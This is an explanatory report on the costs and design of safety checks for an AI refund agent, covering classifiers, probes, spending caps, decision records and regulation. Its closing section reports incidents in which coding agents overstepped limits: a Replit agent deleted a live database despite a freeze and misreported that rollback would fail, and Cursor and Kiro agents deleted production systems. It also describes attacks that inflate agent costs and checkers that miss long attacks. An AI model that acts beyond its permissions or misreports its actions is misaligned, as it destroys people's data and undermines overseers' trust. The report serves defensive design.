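The total is $1,821 a month, more than the $1,000 the shop would lose to wrong refunds in an ordinary month with no controls. The controls are therefore justified only if they also protect against attacks and harms other than wrong refunds, such as sending a customer's address to a stranger.

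Upkeep costs about the same however many emails arrive. It comes to 6 cents an email for this shop, but would be 60 cents for a shop that gets a tenth as many. A very small shop should therefore rely mostly on limits that need little maintenance, such as the $200 cap inside the refund tool.

### The cost of two-stage checking

When a fast check decides which calls need a thorough one, as in auto mode, the total cost is

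$$C = N c_1 + F c_2,$$

where $N$ is the number of calls, $F$ is the number flagged, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs of one fast and one thorough check.

At the rates Anthropic published for auto mode, with 80 dangerous calls among the shop's 80,000, the fast check sends about 6,870 calls to a second, thorough check. If a thorough check costs 20 times as much as a fast one, the two stages together cost as much as about 217,000 fast checks. Running the thorough check on every call would cost as much as 1.6 million, so two-stage checking costs about 14% as much.

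Dividing the formula by $N c_2$ shows where the 14% comes from:

$$\frac{C}{N c_2} = \frac{c_1}{c_2} + \frac{F}{N} \approx 5\% + 8.6\%.$$

Even if the fast check were free, the 8.6% would remain. To reduce the cost further, the shop would need a fast check that flags fewer calls, which would probably miss more of the dangerous ones.

The flag rates come from a coding agent used by Anthropic's own employees, and the price ratio of 20 is an assumption. At a ratio of 5, two-stage checking would cost 29% as much as thorough checking. At a ratio of 20, it would cost 35% as much if the fast check flagged 30% of the shop's calls. The shop can find its own flag rate by running the fast check for a week without blocking any calls.

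The formula also leaves out the cost of handling blocked calls. Dropping the second stage would save the shop $275 a month in model charges but cost about $6,500 in clerks' time on the extra blocked calls. The formula doesn't include delay either. If flags were independent, about half of all emails that need eight calls would have to wait for at least one thorough check. Customers on the phone might notice this delay, though those who email won't.

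An attack raises the cost of checking when the shop most needs it. If someone sent 2,000 hostile emails and the fast check flagged every call they led to, the model charges for checking them would be about $670, more than the charges for a normal month. A budget that doesn't allow for this would run out during the attack.

### Measured overhead

The best measurements come from classifiers that stop people from misusing a chatbot, for instance to get help with chemical weapons. These classifiers inspect conversations, not tool calls, so their accuracy may not carry over to agents. Their costs still show how much a developer can save by redesigning a check.

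Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the company's earlier classifiers added 23.7% to computing costs, while the new ones add about 1%. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the steps between the two. They paid people to look for ways around each version, and counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

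| Version | Computing cost (earlier system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100 | 0.019 |
| One classifier that sees the question and answer together | 150 | 0.009 |
| A small classifier, then a larger one for flagged cases | 27.8 | 0.009 |
| A probe, then a classifier for flagged cases | 3.5 | 0.005 |

The last version was the cheapest and the hardest to break. But testers found only 13, 2, 5 and 1 vulnerabilities in the four versions, so the differences among the last three could be due to chance.

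In the third version, the small classifier cost about a third as much as the larger one and passed on about 10% of traffic. The two-stage formula predicts that the small classifier would account for 77% of the total cost, the share Cunningham and colleagues report. The main saving came from updating the larger classifier, which cut costs to a third on its own. Adding the small one in front reduced them by a further factor of about 1.8.

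A probe needs even less computation because it reuses work the main model has already done. As a model processes text, it computes internal numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds up the results to score how harmful the text seems. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or piece of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

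Google DeepMind has had similar results. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note that using a comparable model to monitor every conversation could double the cost of running the service. They tested a probe that classified clear cases itself and sent uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide. Their error score weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so a company more worried about attacks might rank the designs differently.

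Probes need access to a model's activations, which a shop that rents its model over the internet normally doesn't have. It can use a small classifier instead. *SHIELD* (2025) puts the cost at a few cents per 1,000 requests for models that handle images and text. At 5 cents per 1,000, checking all the shop's calls once would cost $4 a month, far below the $160 assumed above for the fast check. An agent's classifier will usually cost more because it has to process the case's history as well as the latest call.

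### Other ways to save

The shop could also check fewer calls or check them later. The charges below use the same illustrative prices and assume the fast check flags the same share of calls each time.

| Method | Monthly model charges | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough check on every call | $3,200 | Nothing |
| Two stages on every call | $435 | A thorough look at calls the fast check passes |
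| Two stages on calls that change something | $163 | Look-ups, including those of the wrong customer |
| Two stages on a random tenth of calls | $43 | Nine-tenths of dangerous calls |
| Two stages overnight, after the calls have run | $435 | Nothing, but refunds and replies have already gone out |

Matching the amount of checking to each action's risk is usually the best place to start. Xu recommends minimal deliberation for actions such as read-only queries and extra verification for those that are hard to reverse. This approach fails when an action is put in the wrong risk group, as with the 51 unsafe project edits that skipped auto mode's classifier in the independent test. The shop can safely skip checks on look-ups only because its credentials already restrict them to one customer.

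Random sampling does little to stop a single dangerous call, but it can reveal a series of them. If the shop checked a random tenth of its refunds and an attacker kept claiming $100, the first claim checked would be the tenth on average, after the attacker had taken about $900. The shop would then need to recognise the fraud and halt similar claims. Sampling can also be used to estimate the error rate, as in the audit of 200 random refunds.

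Smaller checking models can fail on cases that a short test doesn't include. When Kramár and colleagues used short attacks, the small Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 11% and Flash missed 9%. When they buried attacks in very long prompts full of computer code, Flash Lite missed 55% and Flash missed 6%. A simple probe that averaged its score over the whole text missed 14% of the short attacks and 99% of the long ones. A shop that tests a cheap checker only on two-line emails could easily overlook this problem, and an attacker can paste in as much text as the shop accepts.

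Prompt caching stores the model's work on text it has already processed, so every check still runs. In auto mode, it lets the classifier's second stage reuse almost all of the first stage's work, according to Anthropic. Caching verdicts is riskier. If the software allowed a $45 refund on Monday and reuses that approval on Tuesday, the refund is approved again without a check on whether the shop has already paid it.

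Reviewing actions after the fact avoids delay and suits notes and other changes that staff can easily reverse. For refunds, it can only help the shop recover money or catch the next improper refund.

### Spending caps and runaway loops

A limit on the agent's spending is a safety control because it stops an agent stuck in a loop, but a limit on the shop's spending on checks can leave dangerous calls unchecked. The shop should keep separate budgets for the two, because a looping agent could otherwise use up the money meant for checking it.

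Loops are expensive because the model processes the whole history again at every step. If the first input has $s$ tokens and each step adds $m$ more, $n$ steps process

$$sn + \frac{m\,n(n-1)}{2}$$

tokens of input. With 5,000 tokens at the start and 1,000 more per step, an ordinary eight-call email uses 68,000. A loop of 200 steps uses 20.9 million, or about 300 times as many for 25 times the steps. If the ordinary email costs 10 cents, the loop costs about $31. A limit of 12 steps would have stopped it at 19 cents. Prompt caching would reduce all these amounts, but a loop would still cost far more than an ordinary email.

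*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets, taken from the public issue trackers of 21 software projects. The most expensive cost one user about $2,150. Retry loops were the largest group in the full catalogue of 110 entries, which also includes missing features and requests for spending controls. Khan searched for projects with this kind of problem, so the catalogue shows that overruns recur in independently built software but not how common they are.

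Attackers can cause overruns. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which attacks raised the cost of a query by up to 658 times. An attacker might return a false error that prompts endless retries, or supply a huge document that stays in the model's input. If a customer's attachment added 20,000 tokens after the first of eight calls, the model would process those tokens seven times, and the email would use 208,000 tokens instead of 68,000. The agent could still answer correctly, so testing its answers wouldn't reveal the attack.

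A cap on the total stops such an attack only after the money is spent. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) adds an alarm for sudden growth. Its moderate setting triggers the alarm when one turn adds more than 10,000 tokens, or more than three times the size of the first input, with a minimum of 2,000 tokens. It also allows three calls per turn and 15 in total. The shop's attachment would trigger the alarm before the model had processed it once. A long PDF from an honest customer would trigger it too, so the software should shorten the file or send the case to a clerk.

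Alerts that arrive after each call are too late to enforce a strict spending cap. The software has to set aside the most a call could cost before making it, then return any unused amount to the budget. Khan found that a cautious estimate set aside about six times the real cost on average, so an agent can hit its cap with money left. More exact estimates added one or two seconds per call. Spending is harder to cap for models that reason at length before answering, because providers charge for hidden reasoning that the usual limit on output may not cover.

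Delegation can also push spending over a cap, for example when two helper agents both find that $1 remains and each spends it. When Khan ran helpers at the same time with a carelessly written counter, spending exceeded the cap in all 30 runs. Spending never exceeded the cap with a counter that locked the budget during each update. For a single agent, a four-line counter worked as well as Khan's specialised software, so even a small shop can use this control.

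### When the money runs out mid-task

Suppose the agent's budget runs out just after it refunds a $45 kettle. The customer has her money but no reply, and her record has no note. She writes again, and a clerk has to work out what happened. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes software for running agents, notes that an accounting failure can't undo an effect the agent has already had outside the system. It also keeps budgets separate from permissions, so an agent with budget left still needs permission to act.

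Agents don't reliably manage their own budgets. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) reports on 60 runs, each with a budget of 5 million tokens, in which agents tried to turn their abilities into reusable programs that need little compute. Agents ran out of tokens in 21 runs. When the researchers repeated those runs without cutting the agents off, some did substantially better, so poor budgeting explained part of the weak results. Another agent submitted an incomplete file and declared the task finished with almost all of its budget unused.

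Warning an agent as it uses up its budget may help. In *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), the agent is notified each time it uses another tenth of its budget and told to finish at nine-tenths. If the budget runs out anyway, the system submits the agent's last output. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) stops the search when little money remains and there is no answer yet, then makes the model answer from its most promising unfinished attempt. Both rules suit question answering, where a rough answer may be better than none. But a refund agent forced to decide early might pay before checking for earlier refunds, so it should pass the case to a clerk instead.

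Chen and colleagues set money aside from the start. Out of a total cap $H$, they reserve a fixed fraction $\rho$ for recovery:

$$R_0 = \lfloor \rho H \rfloor, \qquad E_0 = H - R_0.$$

Ordinary work can spend only its own budget, $E_0$. When a step exhausts its budget or the software detects a loop, ordinary work freezes, and recovery attempts must draw on a separate reserve, $R_0$. Nothing can refill the reserve, and the number of recovery attempts is fixed for the whole run. Without these rules, an attacker could cause repeated failures and get more money for each one. Recovery can still fail, and the spending guarantee depends on the surrounding software being sound.

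The shop also needs a reserve for checks. If the agent may take 12 steps and every one needs both stages, checking a single email costs 50 cents at the prices above, compared with an average of about 4 cents. The shop can set aside the full 50 cents for each email because nearly all of it is returned unspent. Before a refund, the software should also confirm that enough money remains to check the call, record the payment and write to the customer.

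The safe stop shouldn't need a model. Ordinary software can cancel the agent's credentials, save a list of what it has done and send the customer a standard message, even with no model budget left. A clerk still has to sort out each stopped case. If 1% of emails reached the cap and each took five minutes, the clerk's time would cost $250 a month. If the account that pays for safety checks runs out first, the shop should treat it like any other safety-check outage and hold refunds until someone adds money.

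### What to cut first

Suppose the shop has to save $500 a month. Its monthly cost, including losses, is roughly

$$V(a + k + r m L),$$

where $V$ is the number of emails, $a$ is the cost of the agent's work on each, $k$ is the cost of checking it, $r$ is the number of dangerous calls per email, $m$ is the share that get through, and $L$ is the average loss from each. Reducing $V$ lowers every part of the cost. Reducing $k$ saves money on checks but usually raises $m$.

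Dropping the classifier would save $821 a month, including the cost of the clerk's time reviewing blocked calls. It would also let through about 66 more dangerous calls a month, so the shop would lose money if those calls cost more than about $12 each on average. One reply containing a stranger's address could easily take staff several hours to deal with.

The shop could instead reduce the number of emails the agent handles. If 3,000 of them only ask where a parcel is, ordinary software could reply with a tracking link. That would save $540, at 10 cents per email for the agent's work and 8 cents for checks. But it would save money only if staff didn't have to answer those emails instead, which would cost $7,500 at $2.50 each.

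Reducing autonomy can save a similar amount. If ordinary software ran the five look-ups in a fixed order, about 50,000 calls a month would no longer need a classifier, which would save roughly $510. The shop could also spend less on the agent itself, since the model would no longer choose each look-up. Skipping the checks while the agent still chose the look-ups would save the same $510, but the agent could still make mistakes.

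Some checks should be cut first. In Anthropic's study of paid testers, adding human approval to the classifier raised the share of dangerous commands stopped by less than one percentage point. If the shop had a clerk approving every call and found the same, it should drop those approvals before turning away customers. More checking can also add cost without improving accuracy. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) compared two settings that sent different numbers of borderline cases to a more expensive classifier. On four sets of test data, the combined score for misses and false alarms differed by only a few thousandths. On another, the setting that sent more cases raised the average time from 59 to 75 milliseconds.

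The classifier might be poor value for some shops. If only 8 calls a month were dangerous, a shop would pay about $114 for each one the classifier stopped, more than the largest refund the agent can issue without review. A shop whose agent could do nothing worse than issue a wrong refund might reasonably drop the classifier and rely on the cap, the daily limit and an audit.

The shop can also use the refund reviewer's made-up test cases to test its other checks, by counting the bad calls that each check catches and the others miss. A month in which a check against attacks catches nothing is weak evidence that the check is unnecessary, because there may have been no attacks that month. The hard limits should stay whatever the count, and they cost almost nothing to run.

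### Who pays for the checks

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the extra tokens used by the classifier that checks an agent's actions in auto mode. It planned to do the same for Enterprise customers and for those who use its models through the API or cloud providers. Before the change, users paid a little more to run their agent with these checks than without them. Anthropic now bears that cost for subscribers on the first four plans, so it has a reason to make the classifier cheaper to run.

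Removing the charge probably encourages people to keep the checks on, but it is hard to tell by how much. Anthropic announced on the same day that auto mode would become the default, so either change could explain a rise in use. The shop can apply the same idea by paying for checks from a central budget. If the customer service team had to pay for each check itself, its manager would have a reason to ask for fewer.

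Companies seem to be expanding their use of AI faster than their testing of it. In a 2026 study by the security company HackerOne, 94% of enterprises had expanded their use of AI over the past year, while 66% tested it regularly. HackerOne's product chief cites the study in *Why agentic AI is no longer a free magic tool*, a TechRadar opinion article, which argues that businesses expected high-end work at consumer prices and now face larger, less predictable bills. HackerOne benefits when companies buy more security testing. The percentages don't show whether the other third had cut back on testing or never started, or whether cost was the reason.

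## Recording the trade-offs

Each of the shop's limits came from a calculation or an argument, but the software contains only the result. Suppose a year after launch, a new engineer finds a line in the refund tool that sends every refund above $100 to a clerk. Customers complain about the wait, so she wants to raise the threshold to $150. She can't tell from the code whether the $100 came from a law, a past fraud, a cost estimate or a guess.

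The review requirement came from a cost estimate that assumed 1% of refunds are wrong. If the error rate on large refunds has since fallen to 0.5%, a review pays for itself only on refunds above $200, which is the most the tool will pay. The reviews could then be dropped if honest mistakes were the only concern. If the requirement had been introduced because of a past fraud, dropping the reviews could be expensive.

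A decision record is a short dated document stating a design choice, the alternatives, the reasons and the accepted consequences. It lets someone who later questions the choice quickly find out why it was made. Developers publish few such records about their agents, and a record soon loses its value unless someone reviews it when the model or its tools change.

### What a later reader needs to know

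The engineer needs to know which goal the shop favoured and what it gave up. An auditor will also ask what evidence the shop had and who accepted the remaining risk. That person must have the authority to do so. A developer can set a $5,000 daily limit in a settings file, but only the owner can decide that the shop can bear a loss of that size.

An incident investigator needs both the record of trade-offs and the log of tool calls. Suppose a thief sends 28 false claims of $95 in one day and the agent pays all $2,660. The log shows that every refund was under $100, matched a delivered order and went to the original card, so the agent followed the rule. The record shows that the owner had accepted losses of this size so that honest customers could get small refunds within minutes. The investigator can then ask the owner whether she would still accept them. If the log had shown a payment to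 a different card, the fault would have been in the refund tool, not the rule.

Jin and colleagues treat the lack of a usable log as a security threat, which they call repudiation. Without one, the company running the agent can't determine which tool call or decision caused a failure. Jin and colleagues' software records structured events and traces that an investigator can replay. A replay shows how the agent used its permissions, but not why anyone granted them.

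### Nygard's format and what agents add

The programmer Michael Nygard proposed a format for decision records in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011). He was concerned that people who join a project and come across a puzzling decision can only accept or reverse it blindly if they don't know the reasons for it.

His record has five parts. The title names the decision. The context describes the pressures on the team, including political ones, in neutral language. The decision begins with "We will". The status is proposed, accepted, deprecated or superseded. The consequences include the bad ones. The record fits on one or two pages, because nobody reads or updates large documents.

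The team numbers its records and keeps them with the code. When it reverses a decision, it keeps the old record and marks it as superseded. The consequences of one decision often become the context for the next. For example, the shop's daily limit makes customers wait when a batch of kettles is faulty, and that wait is a reason to decide how many staff may approve refunds.

There was little evidence for the format when Nygard proposed it. Cognitect had used it on a few projects for about three months, and the six to ten developers who had worked on them said they appreciated the context it gave them. This is the company's own account of its method, with no comparison group. But writing a page of text takes little effort, so a team doesn't need much evidence to try the format.

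Nygard's five parts don't include rejected alternatives, the name of whoever accepted the risk, or a date for reviewing the decision. A team deploying an agent should add all three, along with fields for what the agent can do and how well it does it, such as its permissions and measured error rates. A choice of database stays in force until someone edits the code, but an agent's behavior can change as soon as its supplier updates the model.

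### A record for the refund rule

This record is an illustration, with invented names, dates and test results.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Record 14: Automatic refunds up to $100 |
| Date and status | Accepted on September 1, 2026. Supersedes Record 9, which allowed automatic refunds up to $25. |
| Context | The agent handles about 2,000 refunds a month, averaging $50. Customers want a quick answer. Anyone can email a false claim, and neither the agent nor a clerk can see the kettle. |
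| Decision | We will let the agent issue refunds of up to $100 without review. We favour speed and autonomy over catching every wrong refund, within limits that the refund tool enforces. |
| Rejected alternatives | Reviewing every refund would cost $2,000 a month to prevent about $430 of mistakes. Reviewing none would save $200 a month in clerk time but lose about $255 to mistakes that the clerk now catches. |
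| Tools and permissions | The agent can read the sender's own orders for 15 minutes. The refund tool accepts only an order number and an item, and pays only the original card. |
| Autonomy limit | 12 tool calls per email, one refund per item, $200 per refund, and $5,000 a day in automatic refunds. |
| Approval rule | A clerk reviews refunds above $100, and all refunds once we reach the daily limit. She may approve 30 a day. A manager reviews the rest as a list. |
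| Measured error rates | On the current model version, 3 of 1,000 drafts between $25 and $100 were wrong, so the true rate is probably below 0.8%. Above $100, 2 of 200 were wrong. The clerk caught 51 of 60 made-up bad refunds. We have not measured how often false claims succeed. |
| Cost ceiling | $500 a month for reviews and audits, which now cost $400. At the ceiling, large refunds wait until the owner decides whether to spend more. |
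| Failure behaviour | If a refund check is down, refunds wait. After a timeout, the tool retries with the same key. Refunds with an unknown result count toward the daily limit. |
| Accepted consequences | Mistakes on small refunds will cost about $210 a month. A thief could take $5,000 in a day, or about $3,700 a week without setting off the alert below. Honest customers will wait on days when we reach the limit. |
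| Risk accepted by | Ruth Hale, owner |
| Reopen if | We change the model, a tool or a permission. The monthly audit of 200 refunds finds three or more errors. Automatic refunds exceed $20,000 in any seven days. Any refund goes to the wrong card. |
| Review date | December 1, 2026 |

The alert goes off when automatic refunds reach $20,000 in a week. They normally come to about $16,300, so a thief could add just under $3,700 a week without triggering it. That is about $16,000 a month, far more than honest mistakes cost. Hale might have missed this if she had only approved "a weekly alert". Having seen the number, she might pay for spot checks on claims.

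Writing down the error rates also shows that the case for reviewing large refunds is weak. With only 2 errors in 200, the true rate could be well below the measured 1%. Given how many mistakes the clerk catches, her reviews pay for themselves only if the rate is above about 0.8%. By December she will have checked another 600 large refunds, which should give a better estimate.

### Signs of a useless record

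A poor record of the same decision might read: "We will use an AI agent to automate refunds, with appropriate safeguards and human oversight. This will improve the customer experience."

If the agent paid a thief $20,000, the team could still call its safeguards appropriate, because the record contains no figure to judge the loss against. A reader also can't tell whether anyone considered reviewing every refund, so the next team may spend a week working out that it costs too much. The decision has no name on it, so nobody had a personal reason to refuse it. Because the record has no trigger for revision, its status will still be "accepted" after the shop changes models.

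A record that lists only benefits probably leaves out whatever the team gave up. A figure such as "99% accurate" is of little use without the number and kind of cases tested. For example, an agent that handled 99 out of 100 refunds correctly could still have a true error rate above 5%. A record dated after the launch suggests that someone wrote it to justify a choice the team had already made.

### Risk registers, system cards and safety cases

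Companies already keep other documents about risk, and a decision record doesn't replace them.

| Document | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Risk register: a list of dangers, each with a likelihood, a severity, a response and a person responsible | Whether the shop has thought of refund fraud, and who watches for it | Why the daily limit is $5,000 and not $3,000 |
| System card: a developer's description of a model or product, with test results | How the model did in the developer's own tests | How it does with the shop's tools, customers and refund policy |
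| Safety case: a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use | Whether the evidence supports a specific claim, and on what assumptions | Dangers that its writers overlooked |
| Decision record | Which option the shop chose, and why | Whether the limits work in practice |

A safety case takes the most work, but writing one can expose mistakes that are easy to miss in the other documents. Suppose the shop claims that fraud can cost it no more than $5,000 a day. It argues that only the refund tool can send money, and that the tool adds each automatic refund to a running total before paying and stops at $5,000. As evidence, the shop could list everyone who holds a payment key, and send the tool hundreds of test refunds at once to check that the total stays correct.

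The argument has a gap, because the daily limit doesn't count refunds that a clerk approves. A thief who also fooled the clerk could take another $6,000, since she may approve 30 refunds of up to $200 each. The shop could lose $11,000 in a day, not counting anything the manager approves.

A small shop probably only needs to correct the decision record, without writing a full safety case, because its possible losses are limited and nobody would get hurt. A hospital whose agent orders drugs for patients should write a full safety case.

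### What developers disclose

The best public evidence of what developers disclose comes from the AI Agent Index, a database that academic researchers compile. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) covers 30 agents as of December 31, 2025. The researchers chose them from 95 candidates. Each had to be a general-purpose product that could make at least three tool calls on its own, and had to be prominent, for instance by having a developer worth at least $1 billion. The sample has 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms on which businesses build their own agents.

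For each agent, the researchers filled in 45 fields about the product, developer, technical design, autonomy, interactions with other systems, and safety. They used public information and gave developers four weeks to send corrections. They received substantive comments on only four of the 30 entries.

| Finding | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Developer discloses no results from internal safety tests | 25 |
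| No public information on testing by outsiders | 23 |
| No documented default for telling people that they are dealing with an AI | 21 |
| No documented guardrails | 9 |
| Developer reports scores on capability benchmarks | 9 |

The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields, or 56%. The share was highest for the business platforms, at 66%, and lowest for chat products, at 44%. Developers of more autonomous agents didn't disclose much more. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, a summary on the project's website, developers disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only 4 of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy.

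A filled field may still contain little evidence. Filled fields average 14 words. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields, but its entries on safety testing refer to the system card for its underlying model, Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers also give inconsistent counts in places. They list four agents with their own system cards in the main findings but count two in one case study.

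The Index has no field for a developer's reasons or for the options it rejected. A reader can learn that some browser agents ask for approval before a payment, but not what their developers weighed against the interruption. Developers may keep good records of this internally, so the gaps are evidence only of what they publish. Some have published more since the cutoff, including Anthropic, which published miss rates for its auto mode.

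The first edition of *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) had already found ample information about what agents can do but little about their safety. It covered 67 systems and used broader criteria than the later one, so comparing the two editions can't show whether disclosure has improved.

The gaps on business platforms matter most to a company like the shop, which would probably build its agent on one. Staufer and colleagues found, for example, that HubSpot names a firm that tested its Breeze platform by trying to break into it, but gives neither the methods nor the results. They also point out that the platform's maker can't anticipate every use and the business using it can't inspect the underlying model. The shop can't supply the details HubSpot leaves out, so its record should note which safety claims it has taken on trust.

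### What law and official guidance require

The EU's AI Act comes close to requiring decision records. Anyone who puts a high-risk AI system on the EU market will have to prepare technical documentation that covers the main design choices, the reasons for them, and any trade-offs in how the system meets the Act's requirements. They must keep it for ten years and show it to regulators on request, but need not publish it.

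The Act also requires automatic logs and a design that lets people override or stop the system. A business that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and must keep the logs for at least six months.

The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. Refunding kettles isn't a listed use. If the shop also let its agent decide which customers may pay in instalments, the agent would probably be judging their creditworthiness, which is a listed use.

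The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), advises companies to limit an agent's tools at the planning stage and to divide responsibilities clearly among their own staff and outside vendors. It recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as payments above a set amount. It also recommends regular audits of whether human oversight still works, and the shop's made-up bad refunds would provide these audits.

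IMDA released version 1.5 of its agentic AI governance framework in May 2026. MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026) reports that the update draws on feedback from more than 60 companies and includes case studies involving Google, Tencent and others. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it adds material on third-party agents and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

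The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has concentrated on security controls. Its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* proposed sets of controls for several uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. Another NIST project, on how to identify agents and set their permissions, took public comments until April 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury. NIST's work isn't binding, but Pillsbury expects it to influence regulators and large buyers. A small company may therefore first see these controls in a customer's contract. A team can use a list of controls as a reminder to limit refunds, but it still has to choose the amount and record why.

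### When models change every month

A record that names a model version can be out of date within weeks. Test results for the old model may not apply to its replacement, and an outdated record can be worse than none if it leads an auditor to believe that the current agent has been tested.

The error rates in the record go out of date this quickly because they depend on the model, but the $200 cap and Hale's decision about what the shop can afford to lose don't depend on it. The shop should write the model version beside the error rates and keep the detailed results in a separate test report. *Architecture Decision Record*, a page on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, similarly recommends keeping the record to about a page and linking to supporting material.

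The shop can also have ordinary software enforce the triggers, so that nobody has to remember to check. Each time the agent starts, the software compares the model version, tools and permissions with those in the record. If any differ, the software lowers the limit on automatic refunds to $25 until Hale accepts a new record.

Retesting is the expensive part. If the shop changed models every month and checked 1,000 drafts each time, it would spend $12,000 a year, about four times what it now loses to honest mistakes. Changing models twice a year would reduce that to $2,000, if the supplier keeps the old version available that long. But the shop would then have to wait for improvements in newer models, including any better resistance to attacks.

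A supplier may also change a model without changing its name. The comparison would then find no difference, and the shop would have to rely on the monthly audit. If the error rate jumped from 0.3% to 2%, a random sample of 200 refunds would contain three or more errors about three times in four, so the shop would probably notice within a month. At the old rate, that many errors would turn up in only about 2% of months.

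Too many triggers would bring back approval fatigue. If Hale had to sign a new record every time someone reworded the agent's instructions, she would soon sign them without reading them. For small changes like this, the shop could automatically rerun a short set of tests and involve her only if the results get worse.

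## Where each goal gave way in deployed systems

Developers rarely publish how they traded one goal against another, so outsiders often learn which goal a team favoured only when something goes wrong. Four incidents between July 2025 and June 2026 left enough public evidence to infer those priorities. In all four, the agent could do more than its task required, and nothing outside the model stopped it in time.

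Other companies have deliberately given up speed or autonomy. OpenAI shelved a model in September 2026 because it didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope, and most large companies in one survey keep even their most advanced agents on fairly simple tasks. It is harder to tell whether those choices were worthwhile, since nobody reports accidents that were avoided.

### Two deleted databases

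In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit, a service whose agent builds programs from plain-language descriptions. Fortune (2025), citing Lemkin's posts, reported that the agent deleted the project's live database despite a "code and action freeze", a ban on changes to the live system. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

The freeze seems to have been only an instruction to the model, because Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by promising a planning mode in which users could work with the agent without risking their code. He called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never be possible. Replit also began to separate the development database from the live one automatically, so that an agent working on a new feature can't delete live data. Until then, its design had favoured speed and autonomy. Beginners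 could get started faster with one database, but the safety of the live data depended on the model following an instruction.

The agent told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data himself and later said he should have challenged the agent's answer. Fortune also reports that the agent said it had panicked. A model's explanation of its earlier actions is also generated text and can be wrong, as this agent was about the rollback, so a log of the agent's tool calls would be much better evidence of what happened.

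A similar deletion on April 24, 2026 disrupted the business of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, the company's coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. With a single command to Railway, which hosts PocketOS's data, the agent deleted the live database and its backups within nine seconds. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts the resulting outage at 30 hours.

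TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that PocketOS had given the agent production-level access. When the founder, Jer Crane, asked for an explanation, the agent said it had guessed which environment the command would affect. If that is right, the agent made an honest mistake about the command's reach. Crane blamed "systemic failures", not just one bad command. Railway at first appeared unable to recover anything but restored the data within days, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware.

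A credential that worked only in the staging environment would have prevented the deletion. Railway's remedy included widening its policy of holding deletions for 48 hours before they become final. A delay doesn't require anyone to predict the mistake, and it works equally well whether an agent, a hijacker or an engineer sends the command, provided someone notices within the 48 hours.

The shop in the running illustration could use the same idea. Its agent issues about 67 refunds a day, worth about $3,300 in total. The refund tool could hold them until six o'clock and pay them after a clerk has spent five minutes checking the list. This would cost about $75 a month and make customers wait a few hours longer, but the clerk could stop a mistaken batch of refunds before it was paid.

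### The AWS outage

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a 13-hour interruption in mid-December 2025 after engineers let Kiro, its AI coding agent, make changes to a system that customers use. Four people told the Financial Times that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who ran them, and the engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

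Amazon blames user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, rather than AI, and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The outage affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their spending, in one region, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The newspaper also reported a second outage involving another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but a senior AWS employee told the newspaper that there had been at least two outages, which were small and foreseeable.

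The accounts of the December incident disagree more about blame than about facts. An engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, but most engineers would hesitate before deleting a live system, and a company that gives its engineers broad permissions relies on that hesitation. It can't rely on an agent to hesitate, so permissions that are acceptable for an engineer may be too broad for the agent she runs.

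Amazon adds that Kiro requests authorization by default before it takes any action. Either the engineer approved the deletion, in which case the approval step failed, as such steps often do when prompts are frequent, or somebody had configured Kiro not to ask, in which case AWS had no approval step at all. The published accounts don't establish which happened.

Thirteen hours is more downtime than a service with 99.9% availability has in a year, though going that long without a spending report probably did little harm. AWS then made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. This slows every change that needs such access, including those that no agent touches.

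### An OpenAI agent on the Medicare portal

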